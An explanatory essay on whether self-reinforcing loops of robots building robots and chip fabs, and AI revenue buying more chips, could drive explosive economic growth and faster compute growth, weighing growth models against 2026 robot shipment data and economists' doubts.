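If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 23% (a factor of 2^0.3), because the workers can't make full use of twice as many machines. If it doubles both, output doubles. Companies can turn this year's output into new factories, but they can't turn it into new people, so today's economy is close to the first case. If companies could buy general-purpose robots, they could expand the workforce along with the factories.

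This gives the loop an *r* of 1 even if technology never improves, because twice as many robots can build twice as much. If the robots also make robot technology slightly better, *r* rises above 1 and growth accelerates. Setting aside regulation and conflict, Forethought therefore puts the chance that this loop accelerates by itself at 80%, or 90% when all three loops run together. Scarce raw materials could lower *r*, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

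The loop also has room for about 17 doublings before it reaches Forethought's limit of about 100,000-fold growth on Earth. Running 100,000 times as many of today's chips would take about 3 million GW, a little under 2% of the sunlight that reaches the planet.

The main delay is building a fab, which takes two years or more. If fab capacity doubled every year and each fab took two years to build, the capacity under construction would always have to be three times the capacity in operation. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that the loop would start no faster than AI progress in 2020–2024 and later reach doubling times of months or less.

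### How quickly robots could reproduce

Davidson and Hadshar estimated the starting speed in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper that 80,000 Hours draws on. They assume today's physical technology and unlimited AI to direct the machines. A network of factories would make the parts for the machines that make the robots, rather than any single robot copying itself.

| Method | Calculation | First result | After adjustments |
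|---|---|---|---|
| How fast factories produce their own value | $5.4 trillion of US manufacturing capital ÷ $2.6 trillion of value added a year | 2 years | About 1 year |
| How fast a robot pays for itself | $100,000 robot ÷ $240,000 of work a year | 5 months | About 1 year |

The $240,000 is a US manual worker's pay of about $40,000, multiplied by three because the robot works around the clock and by two because, with AI directing it, it works as well as the best workers. Five months is too short because the robots would also need new factories, which would be extremely expensive to build in weeks. In the first method, better management by AI shortens the two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives a wider range, with industrial output doubling every few years or even every few months.

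A one-year doubling time also requires robots and factories to put all their output into building more robots and factories. The world reinvests only about 20% of its output. At that reinvestment rate, doubling would take about five years, or 15% growth a year. Governments or companies could concentrate investment on robots and fabs, but that would take resources from other industries. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

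Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later than rapid software progress, partly because AI developers have far less data on physical work than on office work. It would also be slower at first. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, but manufacturers would need years to produce millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. Much later, very small machines might reproduce in days or weeks, as fruit flies do.

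Before any of this happens, AI could raise physical output by directing human workers, watching through their phones or headsets and giving instructions in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers, better-run companies and more people doing manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. Even a small part of that gain would help chipmakers and data center builders, who are short of experienced electricians. It would help less at fabs that are waiting for lithography machines.

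### Revenue that buys more chips

In a simpler loop that needs no robots, AI companies sell the output of their chips and spend the revenue on more chips, which can run more copies of a model and train a better one. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a chip that costs $2 an hour to run. If it could do the work of a human professional, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and its owner would want as many more chips as possible.

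This loop can keep accelerating only if revenue grows at least as fast as compute or compute gets cheaper. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading AI companies have been increasing their compute 3- to 4-fold a year and their revenue 4- to 5-fold. At the middle of both ranges, revenue rises about 2.3-fold each time compute doubles. But better software explains some of that revenue growth, and investors paid for much of the compute. The loop can't yet pay for itself, since the hyperscalers' capital spending now exceeds their operating cash flow.

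There may be room for much more digital work. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's inference chips, about 480,000 H100e, could do the work of 7 million people on tasks that AI can already perform, or about 15 workers per H100e. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and every chip did such work, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2028 could do the work of 5 billion people, more than the world's workforce. The estimate is very uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI is 400,000 to about 300 million workers, and at the low end the 2028 total would be about 290 million.

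Physical work eventually limits this loop. Once every business has more AI analysis than it can act on, another chip earns less than it costs. Even before then, people still have to build any new fab that the revenue pays for, and extra revenue can raise chip prices instead of production, as it has for memory in 2026.

### Growth models without a labor shortage

Epoch AI's "train once, deploy many" argument explains why doubling compute could more than double output. A developer can use twice as many chips to run twice as many copies of a model. The same chips can also train a better model, which gets more done with each unit of inference compute. Epoch AI writes this as:

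output ∝ inference compute × (training compute)^*c*

Here *c* measures how much inference compute a developer can save by training more. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If *c* is exactly 1, doubling both training and inference compute quadruples output. Human workers don't offer the same advantage, because a company has to train each one separately.

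Epoch AI applies this to an imaginary economy in which AI makes chips, nothing else is scarce and chips never wear out. With *c* = 1 and half the chips used for training, the second doubling of the chip stock takes 62% as long as the first, and the third takes 42% as long. The argument has limits even in theory, because developers can trade training for inference only over a few orders of magnitude and every token needs some minimum amount of computation.

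*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's larger model, which covers the whole world economy. Investment buys compute and research, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and some of the output goes back into AI. In the model, very rapid investment is more expensive, and tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest of the economy.

According to 80,000 Hours, the model's default scenario starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. Within five years, world output has doubled and is growing 20% a year. After 15 years, it is 30 times larger and growing 50% a year.

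Epoch AI doesn't regard those numbers as a forecast. Its *AI and explosive growth redux* calls the default path, including 23% growth in 2027, far too aggressive. The model calculates what an ideal planner would do, and by default the planner knows how AI will develop. Optional settings reduce growth by allowing for investors who are uncertain, workers who can't easily change jobs, and developers who capture only part of the value of their research.

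GATE also leaves out robots. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* explains that in the model, AI without a body can replace human labor in every task, and that the default settings immediately assign 20% of world output to AI. The actual share in 2026 is about 0.8%, so the model is more useful for studying how reinvestment works than for predicting when robots will build fabs.

*Data-Driven Automation (2026)* adds another feedback loop, in which economic activity produces data that help automate more tasks. In its model, data and investment in machines can together produce runaway growth, but neither can alone.

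### Where the $10,000 robot comes from

80,000 Hours reports that if companies could make a general-purpose robot for under $10,000, a standard growth model would predict growth of 30% a year. The result comes from *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), but the original is about the cost of computing and electricity for an AI worker and leaves out the cost of the robot.

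Their model uses the production formula above, with technology held constant and AI workers as productive as the average American worker. It starts with the US capital stock of $70 trillion and a workforce of 165 million. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output in AI workers and other capital, growth exceeds 30% a year when:

cost of one AI worker ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

With *s* at 20%, the limit is about $15,000. The same relationship gives the growth rate at other costs, ignoring wear.

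| Cost per AI worker | Growth if 20% of output is invested | Investment needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 40% | 15% of output |
| $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| $30,000 | 19% | 32% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 46% |
| $100,000 | 8% | 75% |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker costs about $15,000. They assume that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, but some of the estimates they draw on are as much as ten times that. At the highest estimate, an AI worker would cost $150,000, which is too expensive for explosive growth at the chip prices they used.

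The $15,000 also covers only one year of a brain's worth of computation, because Erdil and Besiroglu divide a chip's cost over three years by all the work it does in that time. Their model needs the price of a worker that lasts beyond a year. Chips have since become cheap enough to close most of that gap. A GB200 costs about $14,000 per H100e, so at their assumed 40% utilization, the chips for one AI worker cost about $18,000, before servers and electricity.

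Adding a $10,000 robot brings the total to $28,000. The economy would then grow about 19% a year if it invested 20% of its output, or 30% a year if it invested about 31%. Robots and chips also wear out. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if they wore out at 30% a year, the economy would have to invest about 40% of its output instead of 20%. Some East Asian countries have invested that much.

The 30% figure is therefore plausible for an economy with very capable AI and high investment, but cheap robots alone wouldn't produce it. If AI also sped up research, growth could be faster than this model predicts. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

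### Would explosive growth pay for the chips?

If AI infrastructure keeps a fixed share of world output, spending on it grows as fast as the economy. The table combines this growth, adjusted for inflation, with the improvement in price-performance.

| Growth in world output | Doubling time if price-performance improves 49% a year | If it improves 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (about today's rate) | 19 months | 29 months |
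| 10% | 17 months | 23 months |
| 30% | 13 months | 16 months |

Even 30% annual economic growth would not be enough on its own to double new compute every seven months. The share of output going to AI could also rise, but it would have to grow 1.7-fold a year, from 0.8% to 20% in about six years. With today's economic growth, the share would reach 20% in about four years, so 30% growth would delay that point by only about two years.

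It would help much more with a nine-month doubling time. AI's share would then take about 12 years to reach 20%, compared with less than seven at today's growth rate.

Alternatively, chips could get cheaper faster. If AI's share stayed fixed and output grew 30% a year, price-performance would have to improve 2.3 times as fast as it does now. Robots could help by lowering the cost of building fabs and power plants, and competition could cut chipmakers' large profit margins.

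Chip production could also grow much faster than the rest of the economy if robots built fabs first. If fab capacity doubled every year and each wafer supplied 1.2 times as much compute as the year before, new compute would double every nine and a half months. Doubling every seven months would require fab capacity to grow about 2.7-fold a year, which is faster than either estimate of the initial robot doubling time allows. Spending on chips would also have to rise with production unless chips became much cheaper.

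### Humanoid robots and chip fabs in 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint Research figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, counted 19,100 shipments in the first half of the year, up from 5,100 a year earlier. It expects about 60,000 in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026).

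Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary by source. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint reports more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). All the counts show rapid growth from a very low base. The forecast of 500,000 shipments in 2030 implies that yearly shipments will double about every 16 months, slower than the one-year doubling in *The Industrial Explosion*. Even if each of those 500,000 robots ran day and night and replaced three workers, together they would replace only about 0.04% of the world's workforce.

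Some robots already cost less than $10,000. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, sells its R1 for about $5,900, according to TechRider's *Vânzările globale de roboți umanoizi în 2025*. Its G1 costs $13,500, and Tesla aims to sell its Optimus for $20,000 to $30,000, according to IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026). AgiBot, the market leader, took in almost $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its average price was therefore at most about $31,000.

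None of these robots is general-purpose in the sense the growth models require. Most of the recent increase in sales came from theme parks, shops and other public places, where robots greet or guide visitors. Counterpoint says their use in manufacturing and warehouses is still at the proof-of-concept stage. It expects more growth there in the first half of 2027, mainly in logistics, consumer electronics and car parts.

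In one of the best-documented factory trials, robots from the US company Figure AI worked 1,250 hours over 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts. At a human wage of $20 an hour, that work would be worth about $25,000 if the robots matched human speed and needed no supervision. The payback calculation above assumes nearly ten times as much work per robot each year.

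Planned robot production is much larger than current production. Tesla delivered about 150 Optimus robots in 2025 but aims to build a million a year. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car plants, which make about 90 million vehicles a year, might be able to produce 100 million to 1 billion robots a year if converted. Once robots can do useful work, manufacturers might therefore increase production much faster than today's forecasts suggest.

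Chip fabs already use a lot of automation, though very little of it is humanoid. In a modern fab, vehicles on overhead tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software schedules each step. Technicians mostly install, maintain and repair the equipment. Replacing the remaining operators would add little output, because the machines already run day and night.

New chip capacity is limited mostly by how fast crews can build cleanrooms and connect thousands of pipes and cables, and how fast specialists can assemble lithography machines and align their optics. Robots that load car parts are little evidence that robots could do these jobs. If capable robots arrived in 2030 and fabs still took two years to build, the first chips from fabs they built would ship in 2032 at the earliest.

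### Tasks that resist automation

The main economic objection is that a few tasks robots can't do could hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links". Based on US data going back to 1950, they expect growth to accelerate, but only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automated as quickly as the computer industry has, their model would produce runaway growth, but not until around 2060, after the last weak links had disappeared.

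The key question is how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. At the value Jones and Tonetti use, 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy's work would raise output by less than 20%.

Erdil and Besiroglu get much larger gains from a similar formula. They let workers and machines move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, while Jones and Tonetti's example leaves them where they are. If AI automates 90% of tasks, the two approaches give these one-time increases in output:

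| *σ* | Without reallocation | With reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The answer depends partly on how fast people can retrain. Former programmers could move into construction, but they couldn't become skilled electricians in a few months. The speed of automation matters too, because Jones and Tonetti's full model also allows reallocation and still predicts slow growth over the coming decades. Their fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that this is too low and expects at least 30%, because he or she thinks automation will come sooner.

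Chip production may have fewer weak links than the whole economy, since a shortage of kindergarten teachers or nurses would slow GDP growth without delaying a fab. But chip production directly depends on some of the likely weak links. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building among the jobs that people will probably do for decades, and fabs, power plants and data centers all need electricians.

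*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* takes the objection further, arguing that if robots can never do even one essential physical task, human labor remains necessary however much compute there is. "Never" seems too strong, since human bodies show that machines capable of such tasks are physically possible. A delay of several decades is easier to defend, and would still keep this loop from affecting compute growth in the near future.

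### Scarce equipment, regulation and economists' doubts

Robots building fabs would also have to wait for specialized equipment such as EUV machines, so the loop has to include ASML and its suppliers. ASML plans to increase capacity by about 30% in 2027, far less than the 2.7-fold yearly growth in fabs that a seven-month doubling would need.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply to this kind of objection by pointing to China, whose economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years. Growth of 30% would only be double that peak, and AI would be helping to build. This is a reasonable defense of 30% growth for a whole economy, but it offers much less support for the growth in fab capacity that seven-month doublings require.

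Governments could also slow the loop. In late July 2026, the US banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and related parts, citing national security. Chinese companies ship more than 97% of the world's humanoids, so the ban removes some of the cheapest robots from the American market. Forethought expects the chip production loop to favor countries with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states.

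Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards would be so large. They point out that England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got around the bans and England had repealed them by the 1840s. The bans lasted for decades, though, so this precedent is better evidence that technology spreads than that it spreads quickly.

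Most economists expect much less from robots than the growth models predict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. They saw a 14% chance of a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do all the work in autonomous factories. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for US growth was 3.5% a year. Their 80% interval for 2050 was 1% to 7%.

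Several economists explained that power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build, and that companies take time to adopt new tools. 80,000 Hours argues that economists usually predict low growth because they treat AI as a tool for human workers. That criticism applies less to this survey, because its scenario included robots that replace factory workers. The economists may still have underestimated what such robots would do, since no developed economy has ever had them.

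If the whole world's economy grew at 7% a year, the top of that interval, and AI kept a fixed share of output, new compute would double every 18 months instead of every 19.
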